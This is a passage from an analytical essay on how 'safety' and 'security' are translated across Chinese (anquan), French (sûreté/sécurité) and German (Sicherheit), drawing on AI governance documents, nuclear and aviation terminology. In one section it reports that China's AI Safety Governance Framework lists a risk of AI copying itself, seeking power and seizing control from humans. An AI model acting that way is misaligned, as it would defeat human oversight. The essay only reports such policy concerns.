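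In December 2024, a researcher at the China Institutes for Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the national security authorities, published another interpretation. Concordia AI reports that the essay cites the Third Plenum decision as a reason AI anquan will be a key area of work for the next five years. The risks it covers range from adversarial attacks and deepfakes to China developing AI more slowly than other countries. Few English readers would expect "AI safety" to include falling behind a competitor. Commentators seem to interpret the clause in terms of the risks their own institutions deal with, so a translator should check who is commenting before relying on the comment.

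### Stock phrases and issuing bodies

For years, Chinese leaders have said that AI must be anquan, reliable and controllable. Sheehan writes that the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over AI, not the technical safety of the systems. Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, repeated the phrase in April 2025 in an essay for the party journal *Qiushi*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* reads the phrase as a sign that Chen may be worried about losing control of AI.

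"Controllable" allows both readings, since the controller could be the Chinese state or any human operator. The rest of the essay offers some support for each. Chen discusses espionage, terrorism and Taiwan, and accuses advanced nations of maliciously blocking latecomers in AI, but he also writes that new technologies could reshape civilisation. Still, officials have used the phrase for years, so it is poor evidence of a new concern, and Concordia AI's inference is the weaker one.

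New wording is more informative. Later that month, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018, and the official readout (the government's published summary of the meeting) contained the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges". According to Concordia AI, the Chinese government had never used that phrase about AI before. The readout also included a call for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which fits the earlier grouping of AI with disasters. But it did not mention generative AI or artificial general intelligence, so it does not identify the kind of system that might cause an emergency.

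Other stock phrases have a customary translation. The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for equal emphasis on development and anquan, and for an anquan outlook that is common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable. Both phrases are about states, and anquan is usually translated as "security" in them. Sheehan quotes a related Communist Party slogan that failing to develop is "the greatest threat to security". Using "safety" there would make a doctrine about national strength read like a remark about product design.

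Where there is no such convention, the issuing body can help. In 2021 and 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, issued rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes that required companies to carry out what Sheehan translates as "safety/security evaluations". The purpose was to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed on people's economic and social rights, as one might expect from a regulator of online content. But the same regulator later guided work on a document that uses anquan much more broadly.

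### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, released the first version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and provided its own English text. Although the committee works on cybersecurity, the title and most of the headings use "safety". The text under the headings alternates between "safety" and "security".

| Official English | What the passage covers |
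|---|---|
| "AI's inherent safety risks" | Unreliable output, but also theft of models, poisoned data, back doors, and foreign export restrictions that cut off chips |
| "Security risks" in data collection | Collecting data without consent and using it improperly |
| "Information and content safety" | False information, discrimination, privacy leaks, and threats to national and "ideological security" |
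| "Economic and social security risks" | Faulty decisions in areas such as self-driving and medical diagnosis, and system failures after misuse or attack |
| "Safety and security risks" | The same range of risks that other headings call "safety risks" |

In the framework's English version, "safety" and "security" do not separate accidents from attacks. Export restrictions, a deliberate act by a foreign state, appear under "safety", while a self-driving car's mistake comes under "security". "Social security" is especially misleading because many English readers will think of pensions and benefits. Someone quoting the framework should keep the official wording in the quotation but describe the risk itself outside it.

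TC260 was clearly concerned with more than hackers and forbidden content. The document lists a risk that AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans". This risk comes last in the classification, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes to the traditional social order. Of the countermeasures TC260 recommends for ethical risks, only emergency controls for AI in key sectors would address a system that resisted its operators. The others, filtering training data and checking outputs, are meant to prevent discrimination.

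The phrase "loss of control" also needs checking wherever it occurs. In the passage on self-driving and medical diagnosis, it refers to systems that fail because of improper use or an external attack. The second version of the framework includes a warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where the danger is that people obtain the knowledge, even if the AI follows its instructions. A keyword search would count both uses as evidence of concern about rogue AI.

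Chinese commentators emphasised different parts of the first version. Concordia AI describes four commentaries in *China Information Security*, a journal that a government cybersecurity body oversees. A researcher from that body highlighted the provisions on loss of human control and on aligning AI with human values. Experts at Zhongguancun Lab, a national laboratory, called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns" and cited warnings by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. A standards institute's commentary emphasised developing standards, including the one for generative AI services. These commentators were all writing in a cybersecurity journal about a cybersecurity committee's document, so a reader could not have reliably inferred what anquan covered from the issuing body alone.

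TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. It has five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, and a new category for AI's wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, 2025). It also gives more prominence to control over AI. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that control comes first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI, which says that humans should keep the final decision. The suggested measures include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explainer that the update had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

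Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is primarily for a domestic audience, which seems right. The regulator launched the second version at a domestic cybersecurity event instead of at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first version had already led to domestic standards. However, both versions came with an official English translation, and the first was meant to promote consensus among governments. The audience matters because if the framework were mainly meant to impress foreign governments, its passages on catastrophic risk might be weak evidence of what Chinese officials mean by anquan at home.

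The standards that followed also show which parts of anquan the authorities acted on first. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft plan of 24 current and future standards, including a proposed guide to guardrails against loss of control. Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was working on that guide. By October, some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force, according to Sheehan and Singer, who expect control of politically sensitive content to remain the priority in binding rules. The framework is good evidence that anquan can include catastrophic risks, but an "anquan assessment" required by a Chinese regulation will not necessarily test for them.

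Some English reports call the document a "security" framework. CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025) does so in its headline, even though an official English version with "safety" was available. The article also uses "secure, trustworthy, and controllable" where others would write "safe". The words "ChatGPT said:" are still in the text, so a chatbot probably wrote some of it, and "security" may not have been a deliberate choice. An English reader could wrongly conclude that the 2024 "Safety" framework and the 2025 "Security" framework are two different documents, or that China had changed its emphasis.

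### The pledge by 17 companies

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, endorsed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance works closely with CAICT, a government think tank. The companies promised to set up responsible teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public what their models can and cannot do, and support frontier research. One English copy translates DeepSeek's company name as "DeepQuest", so searching its list of signatories for "DeepSeek" will miss the company.

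The Chinese title uses only anquan, while the English text alternates between "safety" and "safety and security". It uses "security" alone for data and infrastructure, which suits promises about encryption and penetration testing. The last commitment is less clear because its "security risks" include bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, which most English-speaking developers would call safety problems.

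In July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched a CAICT-led successor to the companies' pledge at a conference in Shanghai. The Chinese title still contains the words for "AI anquan commitments", but the English title changed to *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (CnAISDA, 2025). The first commitment shows how the translation changed.

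| Chinese text of July 2025 | English of December 2024 | English of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 安全团队 (anquan teams) | safety teams | security and safety teams |
| 安全风险管理机制 (anquan risk management mechanisms) | safety and security risk management mechanisms | security and safety risk management mechanisms |
| 安全治理 (anquan governance) | safety governance | safety, security and governance |
| 安全负责人 (person responsible for anquan) | leader responsible for AI safety and security | leader responsible for AI security and safety |
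| 安全风险基线 (anquan risk baselines) | safety risk baselines | security and safety risk baselines |
| 安全措施 (anquan measures) | safety measures | security and safety measures |

The July translators used both words every time in this passage, so their version is more consistent than the December one. However, they translated "anquan governance" as three separate things, "safety, security and governance", and they put "safety" first in some places and "security" first in others. Nothing in the Chinese title suggests that the companies had begun to put security first, but someone who compared only the English titles might think so.

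CnAISDA changed the substance of the last commitment on research. It added promises to assess the misuse of AI in frontier fields and to prevent it in high-risk situations, and it removed the earlier reference to bias, discrimination and uncontrollable elements. The new text therefore focuses more on people who abuse AI and less on AI that behaves badly on its own. CnAISDA also added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation.

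### What Singer and Colville can prove

A month after the companies signed the December pledge, Scott Singer, a colleague of Sheehan's at Carnegie, argued that it closely resembled the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit (*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, 2025). Sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had originally signed those commitments. Singer points to similar promises on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), transparency and internal organisation, and to sometimes identical language. He infers that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text, and describes "a surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries on the need for safeguards.

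Later in 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, called this an "imagined convergence". He points out that 10 of the 17 signatories had input into the generative AI standards, and that the companies already knew about these rules when they signed. He concludes that the standards are probably a fair guide to what "AI safety and security" means in the pledge: a party-led effort that puts political security first.

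Singer's evidence for borrowing is strong. Concordia AI also notes the resemblance, as does *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* in AI Frontiers. CAICT made the connection with Western practice fairly explicit when it followed up on the pledge. Concordia AI reports that CAICT asked the signatories to describe their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025, and referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies for managing dangerous capabilities. Three of the Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, have also signed the Seoul commitments, so they apparently see no conflict between those commitments and the pledge.

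Agreement on catastrophic risk is harder to infer. Singer writes that both the Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge promise red-teaming "to identify severe threats", but the pledge does not mention severe threats. It tells companies to concentrate on a large model's general abilities and its performance in fields such as education, healthcare and law. Its closest reference to catastrophe is the phrase about uncontrollable elements. Singer acknowledges that the Seoul commitments are fundamentally about red lines, meaning levels of risk that companies should not cross, and that the Chinese text has more on data and infrastructure. The pledge asks companies to set "realistic safety risk baselines", but a company could comply without naming any danger that would make it stop.

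Colville shows that many signatories helped write rules on political content and must follow them when they file a model with the regulator. He also looked at sample test questions created with help from a body involved in drafting the standard. Under these questions, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and efforts to preserve Uyghur culture can count as undermining national unity.

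Colville then tested some of this on chatbots from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek by asking each to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and praised government policy. Alibaba's listed some programmes but also promoted official initiatives. Zhipu's model also answered that there was "no such thing as a 'democratization process' in Taiwan". He asked only a few questions, but the answers fit what the standard requires.

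None of this shows what anquan means in the pledge. A company can help draft content rules because it must follow them, and separately promise to test whether its model gives useful advice on weapons. The pledge does not refer to socialist values or political content. The chatbot answers show that companies trained or filtered their models for politics, but not whether they also tested them for other dangers. Colville also attributes to Singer a claim about safeguards against "catastrophic AI risks", which Colville explains as keeping AI from going rogue. Singer's article mentions preventing catastrophic risks as an aim of the Seoul commitments, but makes a more limited claim about the Chinese pledge.

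A report that Alibaba published with a state standards institute in April 2025 gives a better idea of how one signatory put anquan into practice. Concordia AI found in it many of the techniques that Western companies use, including red-teaming and Constitutional AI, a method in which written principles guide a model's training. Most of the work aimed to comply with Chinese rules, and the report did not discuss catastrophic risks. This supports Singer on methods and Colville on priorities. But the report covers only one company, and Alibaba may have tested for dangers it did not write about.

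Both authors can therefore be right about their main facts. Chinese companies adopted many of the procedures in the Seoul commitments, and the state's requirements largely determine what they use those procedures to prevent. Singer appears to accept the second point. In October 2025, he and Sheehan wrote that control over politically sensitive content had been the core driver of China's binding AI rules. But the pledge's text does not support the claim that it mainly concerns catastrophic risk or the claim that it mainly concerns political security.

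Colville in effect argues that familiar words misled Singer. Singer is an identifiable reader, but nothing in the context rules out his interpretation. He also gave the Chinese title and listed the differences from the Seoul text himself. Where he went too far, the similar procedures in the two texts explain the error at least as well as the word "safety" does. This is only a possible case of misreading caused by translation.

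### The names of the China AI Safety and Development Association

The association behind the July pledge debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. It brings together universities, laboratories and government think tanks, and its representatives describe it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Anquan Research Network". Its English name, "China AI Safety and Development Association", puts "safety" before "development", replaces "network" with "association" and omits "research".

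Singer and colleagues suggest that the English order may emphasise safety for foreigners while the Chinese order keeps development first at home. The Chinese order needs no special explanation, because "development and anquan" is the usual sequence in party language, as in the 2023 initiative. The English order is more informative, because the translators could have kept the Chinese order but changed it. A speaker at the UN had kept it in September 2024, on a slide with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

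A document that the association shared in Paris offers some further support. Its Chinese text says that countries are willing to cooperate on AI "development and anquan governance". The English version, which Singer and colleagues reprint, says "AI safety and governance", without "development". This one omission does not prove a strategy, and the English title includes "inclusive development". But the change is of the same kind, and in the same direction, as the one in the association's name.

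The evidence on "network" is mixed. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who announced the association in Paris, called it a "Network" in an English op-ed that month. Singer and colleagues thought the English name might still change, and that the founders may have preferred "association" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Paris document suggests that "association" was at least deliberate, because the English version has "national AI safety institutes and associations" where the Chinese has anquan institutes and anquan research networks in various countries.

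In July 2025, the association still used the same English name, although its translators had changed how they rendered anquan elsewhere. In the introduction to the new pledge, members of the "China AI Safety and Development Association" launch the "AI Security and Safety Commitments". Both names use anquan in Chinese. A translator should keep the official English name so that readers can identify the organisation, and give the literal meaning once if the word order matters.

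It is hard to tell from the association's name what it does. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff or budget, or that it tested models itself as the British institute does. Some of its members do run tests, ranging from checks for output that harms China's national image to checks on whether a model can help someone make dangerous chemicals. The association's main job appeared to be representing China abroad, and its website was only in English.

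## French sûreté and sécurité in nuclear power, aviation and AI

French has two words, sûreté and sécurité, where Chinese has only anquan, but which one means "safety" depends on the industry. In nuclear power, sûreté means preventing accidents and sécurité means stopping attackers. In aviation, the meanings are reversed. In AI, public bodies tend to use sécurité for both safety and security.

In ordinary French, sûreté and sécurité are nearly synonyms. *Différence entre sécurité, sûreté et sécuritaire*, a page by Quebec's language office (OQLF), traces both to the Latin securitas, or freedom from worry. A child can sleep en sécurité or en sûreté. In some phrases only one word is idiomatic, so a seat belt is a ceinture de sécurité but a safety pin is an épingle de sûreté. Sécurité is much more common today and has replaced sûreté in many uses. A general dictionary is therefore little help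 with a technical text, and a translator needs each industry's definitions.

### Nuclear power

The French edition of the International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary (AIEA, 2022) defines sûreté nucléaire as achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, so as to protect workers, the public and the environment from undue radiological risks. It defines sécurité nucléaire as preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or deliberate unauthorised acts that involve or target radioactive material or the facilities that handle it.

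These definitions match "safety" and "security" in English engineering, though they overlap. Sûreté covers harm from radiation whatever its cause, and the agency counts malicious acts among the incidents it covers, so sabotage of a reactor concerns both. In effect, the agency defines sûreté by who gets hurt, much as Bloomfield and Rushby do, and sécurité by intent. It admits that the line between the two general terms is not sharp.

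In France, different authorities handle nuclear sûreté and sécurité. The ASNR, an independent regulator created in January 2025, oversees sûreté and radiation protection, according to its *Les acteurs du contrôle de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection* (2026). The minister for ecological transition is responsible for sécurité, and the minister's senior defence and security official drafts the rules, grants authorisations and carries out inspections. The rules for each are separate, but the two authorities meet regularly because their subjects are closely linked.

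When the ASNR describes sécurité, it has to specify that it means the IAEA's definition, which is narrower than the one in France's environmental code. The wider definition goes back to Article 1 of the *Loi n°2006-686 du 13 juin 2006 relative à la transparence* (2006), which uses sécurité nucléaire as an umbrella term for sûreté nucléaire, radiation protection, action against malicious acts, and civil protection after an accident. A leak of radioactive water from a corroded pipe is therefore a matter of sécurité under the French law, but under the IAEA's definition it would be one only if someone had damaged the pipe on purpose.

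The broad sense of sécurité had legal consequences. The bill that became the 2006 law required the government to consult a new nuclear authority on draft rules about sécurité nucléaire. A committee of the French Sénat pointed out in its report that this was wider than sûreté, so the authority would also have to be consulted on rules about civil protection after accidents and protection against malicious acts. Translating the term as "nuclear security" would have suggested that the government had to consult the authority only about malicious acts, while "nuclear safety" would have left those out.

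The wider sense of sécurité also survives in the name of the Haut Comité pour la transparence et l'information sur la sécurité nucléaire. An English reader might wrongly take this for a committee on guards and terrorism, subjects that a transparency body would be unlikely to cover. The *Loi n° 2024-450 du 21/05/24 relative à l'organisation de la gouvernance* (Journal officiel, 2024) requires the ASNR to report to the Haut Comité on public participation and on the main results of research. It also adds the general aim of protecting human health and the environment to the definition of sûreté, which brings that definition closer to the IAEA's.

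Even within nuclear power, the meanings of the two words vary by country. Switzerland reverses French usage in the French text of its nuclear energy act, the *Loi sur l'énergie nucléaire* (Confédération suisse, 2003). There, sécurité covers good-quality components, multiple barriers and backup systems, while mesures de sûreté are meant to stop outsiders from attacking a plant or stealing nuclear material. Operators must keep both a rapport de sécurité and a rapport de sûreté up to date. A French engineer who asked a Swiss plant for its rapport de sûreté, expecting an analysis of possible accidents, would be asking for the security report.

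### How the IAEA and the IRSN keep the words apart

The IAEA wrote its glossary mainly to make its own documents consistent. In principle, all its publications on safety and security should use the definitions it has settled. The intended readers include translators, revisers and interpreters, and the French version prints the English term under each French headword, so they can see which English word *sécurité* stands for. The agency also warns people who draft national laws that usage may differ elsewhere, for example in treaties.

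Even the IAEA was slow to apply this distinction to the names of its publication series. The glossary's footnotes list a 1989 code on the sûreté of nuclear power plants published in the "collection Sécurité", the French name for the agency's Safety Series. The agency still used that name in 1997. Its safety standards now appear in the "collection Normes de sûreté", and since 2006 a separate "collection Sécurité nucléaire" has covered security. Anyone who finds "collection Sécurité" in a bibliography therefore has to check the date before translating it.

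The glossary itself contains one exception. The AIEA definition of sabotage, taken from a 2005 treaty amendment, refers to acts that may harm "la santé et … la sécurité" of staff or the public. This is the ordinary French for "health and safety", but a translator who applied the glossary mechanically would write "health and security".

France's Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN), most of which became part of the ASNR in 2025, distinguished sûreté from sécurité by the events each covers. Its *Approche comparative entre sûreté et sécurité nucléaires* (2009) applies sûreté to earthquakes, fires, burst pipes and misread procedures, and sécurité to acts by people who intend harm and can adapt to the defences they meet, for example by getting round an access control. The paper warns at the start that its definitions come from the IAEA and that the 2006 law defines sécurité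 more broadly.

Much of the practical difference between sûreté and sécurité follows from this. Plant operators share information about accidents to prevent similar ones elsewhere. They keep security measures confidential, because a description of a weakness could help an attacker and news of one attack could inspire another. The state also has a larger role in sécurité: it gathers intelligence, decides which threats a plant must be able to withstand, and sends in the police. The IRSN study describes these differences in enough detail that a reader who forgets which word is which can work it out from almost any paragraph.

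The agency has since changed its definition of sécurité. The definition that the IRSN quoted, a list of acts such as theft, sabotage and unauthorised access, is now a secondary entry in brackets in the AIEA glossary. Sécurité still corresponds to "security", which is probably the most important point for a translator.

### Aviation

In aviation, the Quebec language office (OQLF) gives "aviation safety" as the English equivalent of *sécurité aérienne*. The term covers technical and operational measures to prevent or deal with incidents, including aircraft construction, maintenance, air traffic and staff training. The OQLF's term for "aviation security" is *sûreté aérienne*, which covers preventing or fighting malicious acts. Both entries belong to a collection subtitled "vocabulaire de la sécurité aérienne", so *sécurité* can be an umbrella term here too.

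The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, covers security in Annex 17 to its founding convention. The annex is about protecting aviation against "acts of unlawful interference". Brazil's civil aviation authority (ANAC) cites it in its online term base, which gives *sûreté* as the French equivalent of *security*.

| Source | Preventing accidents | Stopping malicious acts | Umbrella term |
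|---|---|---|---|
| AIEA glossary | sûreté | sécurité | none |
| French law of 2006 | sûreté | no single word | sécurité |
| Swiss nuclear energy act | sécurité | sûreté | none in the licensing conditions, which name both |
| OQLF on aviation | sécurité | sûreté | sécurité, in the subtitle |

Reference works do not always follow the aviation usage. Another entry in ANAC's Brazilian term base translates *programme de sécurité* as "security programme". The definition, taken from ICAO's vocabulary, is a set of rules and activities for improving sécurité. In aviation French this should be a "safety programme", and the same term base uses sûreté for "security". The translator probably misread sécurité because it resembles "security", though a data-entry slip is also conceivable.

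The United Nations library's subject headings have a similar problem. UN Digital Library's *AVIATION SECURITY* lists "sécurité aérienne" as a French variant but not "sûreté aérienne". Someone looking for documents on accident prevention could therefore find documents on hijacking instead. The librarians may have misread the term, or they may have followed everyday French, in which sécurité can mean either safety or security.

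### Where the split came from

Little evidence shows how the two industries came to use the words in opposite ways. Energethique, in a short note on nuclear terms, attributes the different meanings to practice and says they vary with company culture. That is plausible, but the note gives no dates or examples. The IAEA's old series titles are better evidence. They suggest that the nuclear usage was still settling in the 1990s, and that the agency had more reason to standardize it once it began publishing separate security guidance.

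Ordinary French could have supported either choice. The OQLF notes that sûreté can refer to an object's reliability, as in la sûreté des pneus (of tyres), and that it also appears in the names of some police forces, such as the Sûreté du Québec. The first sense is close to nuclear safety and the second to airport security. We can only guess whether engineers and aviation officials had these senses in mind.

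### AI

France's AI institute is the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA). Canada's is the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute in English and the Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle in French. Both names are official, so they are good evidence that sécurité can mean "safety" in AI. The International AI Safety Report is also titled *Rapport international sur la sécurité de l'IA* in French.

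But sécurité is also the usual word for computer security. It appears in the full name of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information, and in the title of *Le Vocabulaire de la sécurité informatique*, a collection of 450 computer security terms from Quebec's OQLF. In ANSSI's name, the sécurité of information systems means protecting those systems, while in the Canadian institute's name, the sécurité of AI mainly means protecting people from AI. The grammar is the same in both, so sécurité de l'IA is ambiguous in much the same way as "AI anquan".

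It is unclear from INESIA's name which meaning of sécurité its founders intended. ANSSI is one of the public bodies that make up the institute, so the institute's work presumably includes computer security as well as the wider testing of models. In English, "safety" or "security" alone would cover only part of this work. Similarly, a French translator who used sécurité for both names of the British institute would hide its change from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025.

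The names of the main institutions therefore now use sécurité for both ideas. These are only a few names, though, and writers of technical documents can add cybersécurité when they need to be precise. The French version of the European Union's AI Act does this in the heading of Article 15, "Exactitude, robustesse et cybersécurité" (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity).

The word sûreté is most likely to come from people trained in industries, such as nuclear power, that already use it for accident prevention. Lydie Evrard, then head of the IAEA's safety and security department, explains in *Renforcer la sécurité informatique pour la sûreté et la sécurité nucléaires* that an intruder in a plant's digital controls could compromise its sûreté or sécurité functions. Sécurité informatique, or computer security, protects both. She mentions AI as a promising technology that also brings new challenges,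 and a nuclear engineer could easily describe its risks in terms of sûreté and sécurité.

Software engineers may also know sûreté from the phrase sûreté de fonctionnement. The AIEA glossary translates this as "dependability", under which it includes reliability, availability and safety. An engineer with this background who writes sûreté de l'IA may therefore be referring partly to whether the system keeps working. Translators have a more practical reason to use sûreté, since they need a second French noun when the English has "safety and security".

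The Quebec office's vocabulary for intelligent transport follows aviation usage. A note in the OQLF's entry *sûreté* distinguishes "sécurité (safety)" from "sûreté (security)" and adds that people generally use the words as synonyms in everyday French and English. In the automated car discussed earlier, a failed sensor would be a problem of sécurité, and a tampered software update would be a problem of sûreté. A French nuclear engineer would reverse the words, and a computer specialist would probably call the tampering a problem of cybersécurité.

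The adjective "sécuritaire" can also mislead. In Quebec it can describe something that presents little or no danger, a use the OQLF says is particular to Quebec. In France it usually refers to law-and-order policies, so "une IA sécuritaire" could sound like AI for policing. "Une IA sûre" works in both places, although it leaves unclear whether the danger is an accident or an attack.

### One sentence in three versions

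A nuclear engineer would translate "the safety and security of AI models" as "la sûreté et la sécurité des modèles d'IA". An aviation regulator would reverse the nouns and write "la sécurité et la sûreté des modèles d'IA". An AI official might write only "la sécurité des modèles d'IA". The table shows how each would probably understand the others' translations.

| French version | Nuclear engineer | Aviation regulator | AI official |
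|---|---|---|---|
| la sûreté et la sécurité | safety and security | security and safety | both, with no clear division |
| la sécurité et la sûreté | security and safety | safety and security | both, with no clear division |
| la sécurité | security only | safety only | both |

The first two versions do no harm as long as the nouns stay together, because each reader still gets both ideas. They cause confusion when a later clause separates the nouns. If the nuclear engineer wrote a rule telling developers to publish their sûreté reports and keep their sécurité reports confidential, an aviation regulator would think it meant publishing the measures that protect a model from thieves and hiding the results of tests for dangerous errors, and nobody would notice the misreading from the wording alone.

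The AI official's version is shorter but loses more of the meaning. A nuclear engineer who follows the IAEA would check access controls and protection against theft, but might not ask whether the model gives wrong medical advice. An aviation regulator would test for wrong advice and might overlook protection against theft. A French nuclear lawyer could understand the official correctly, because sécurité is the umbrella term in the 2006 law. These are possible misreadings by hypothetical readers.

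Both the IAEA and the Quebec office address this problem by printing the English beside the French. A translator can do the same and write "la sûreté (safety) et la sécurité (security) des modèles d'IA". Where a legal text cannot include English, the translator can describe the harm, as French lawmakers did in 2006 when they wrote of preventing and fighting "actes de malveillance" (malicious acts). In AI, this phrase covers both stealing a model and using a working model to hurt other people. If the English "security" refers only to protecting the model, the translator has to specify that the malicious acts are against the model.

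## German Sicherheit and the English loanwords beside it

German engineers often avoid the double meaning of Sicherheit by using the English words. An information sheet on machine controls from the DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's accident insurers, explains Safety as Sicherheit against unintentional hazards and Security as Sicherheit against deliberate ones. Its example of a deliberate hazard is tampering with a controller in a chemical works, which could destroy the plant.

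The accident insurers distinguish Safety from Security by intent, much as Lin and colleagues do in English. For infrastructure, the Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT, a centre for public-sector computing, instead defines Security as protection against attacks from outside and Safety as the safe functioning of complex structures that depend on each other. This definition of Safety is wider than the insurers', because an attack can also stop a power grid from functioning safely. A translator therefore has to check how a German author defines a loanword, even though it looks like plain English.

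Machine builders long managed with one word because they mostly dealt with one kind of problem. A later information sheet from the DGUV (2024) explains that they used to consider only failures without outside interference, such as hardware faults, software faults and operating errors. Networking exposed machines to attackers, so builders also needed the second English word. German writers now use both words like German nouns. Keller (2018), in *Smart Energy Grid der Zukunft*, writes of "Securityprobleme", and the same conference volume mentions a committee of the engineers' association VDI called "Safety & Security".

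### Compounds

The other method is to put a word in front of Sicherheit, as Chinese writers do with anquan. In both languages, the first noun can name the source of danger (Reaktorsicherheit) or the thing protected (Datensicherheit). *Sicherheit*, an essay on the website of the Sudetendeutsche Akademie, lists at least 19 such terms from German technical literature and calls them a "verwirrende Vielfalt" (confusing variety).

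| German | Customary English | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| funktionale Sicherheit | functional safety | Engineers equate it with the loanword Safety |
| Informationssicherheit | information security | Writers may shorten it to Sicherheit after the first use |
| IT-Sicherheit | IT security | English versions sometimes add "safety" |
| Betriebssicherheit | operational safety | Can include rules on cybersecurity |
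| Angriffssicherheit | security against attack | Names the threat, not the thing protected |
| Versorgungssicherheit | security of supply | Needs no attacker |

Funktionale Sicherheit is the most settled of these. According to the DGUV, it aims to protect people and the environment from the machine, usually through a safety-related control system. Betriebssicherheit is less settled. DGUV's *Industrial Security* translates it as "operational safety", but the technical rule cited there, TRBS 1115 Part 1, is about "Cybersicherheit für sicherheitsrelevante Mess-, Steuer- und Regeleinrichtungen" ("cybersecurity for safety-related measuring and control equipment"). The rule belongs under operational safety because an attack on such equipment can injure workers. A translator has to use "security" for the first Sicherheit in its title and "safety" for the second.

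A compound can also fix the meaning of a shorter word that follows it. *KI und Informationssicherheit* (2025), a guide from the digital industry association Bitkom, introduces the "Informationssicherheit von KI" and then refers to the "Sicherheit" of AI models and to possible attacks. "Sicherheit" is ambiguous here only if quoted without the earlier compound. The guide then turns from protecting AI to using AI to strengthen IT-Sicherheit.

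Angriffssicherheit (security against attack) is unambiguous and uses no English. Mockenhaupt (2024), in *Angriffssicherheit und Manipulationssicherheit bei KI-Systemen*, pairs it with Manipulationssicherheit (security against manipulation). A reader who knows no English could understand either term. Neither term fits national security, for which German speakers use plain Sicherheit.

### Sicherheit and Sicherung in nuclear power

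The nuclear industry uses a purely German pair of terms, Sicherheit for safety and Sicherung for security. Switzerland's nuclear energy ordinance, the *Kernenergieverordnung*, gives one inspectorate, ENSI, supervision of "nukleare Sicherheit und Sicherung". German-speaking readers therefore don't face the reversal in the French text of the Swiss nuclear energy act, where sûreté means security.

Even in the nuclear field, Sicherheit can cover both safety and security. ENSI's full name contains only Nuklearsicherheit, although it also supervises Sicherung. In a paper on preserving nuclear expertise, Germany's federal government (Bundesregierung, 2020) lists "Reaktorsicherheit einschließlich Sicherung" (reactor safety including security) among the areas of nuclear Sicherheit. Just before that, it mentions German "Sicherheitsinteressen" (security interests), so one short passage uses Sicherheit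 for both nuclear protection of every kind and the interests of the state. Germany's nuclear waste regulator, BASE, likewise includes a section on the Sicherung of nuclear fuel in transit in a chapter on Sicherheit. A translator who finds Sicherheit alone in a nuclear text cannot assume that it excludes protection against attacks.

Writers on AI could in principle borrow the pair from nuclear power, but Sicherung has other meanings elsewhere. It is the ordinary word for a fuse, and Datensicherung means data backup, so "KI-Sicherung" might sound like a backup copy of a model.

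### The standardisation roadmap on AI

In October 2019, two German standards bodies, DIN and its electrical counterpart DKE, launched a national roadmap for AI standards. In their press release, *Künstliche Intelligenz braucht Normen und Standards* (2019), they ask how standards can help AI to work "sicher und verlässlich". In English, DKE writes that AI systems should work "safely and reliably". The Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity agency, instead translates "sicher" as "secure". It describes its overview document on the "sicherer, robuster und nachvollziehbarer Einsatz von KI" in English as being about "secure, robust and transparent use of AI". Each translation suits its institution, but an English reader would not guess that the German word was the same.

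The wording of one topic in the roadmap varies even more.

| Document | Wording of the topic |
|---|---|
| First edition, German flyer | IT-Sicherheit bei KI-Systemen |
| First edition, English summary | IT Security (and safety) in AI systems |
| Second edition (2022), English flyer | Security/safety |

DIN and DKE put "and safety" in brackets in the English summary, but the German wording in DIN's flyer has no equivalent. Perhaps the translators knew that the chapter covered more than its title indicated. The German slides in DIN's *Normungsroadmap KI* (2021) support this a little, because they label Safety, Security and Privacy separately while the working group is called "IT-Sicherheit". For the second edition, DIN shortened the English to "Security/safety". Someone who compared that flyer with the German one for the first edition might wrongly conclude that the standards bodies had added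 safety in 2022, when the earlier English summary had already mentioned it.

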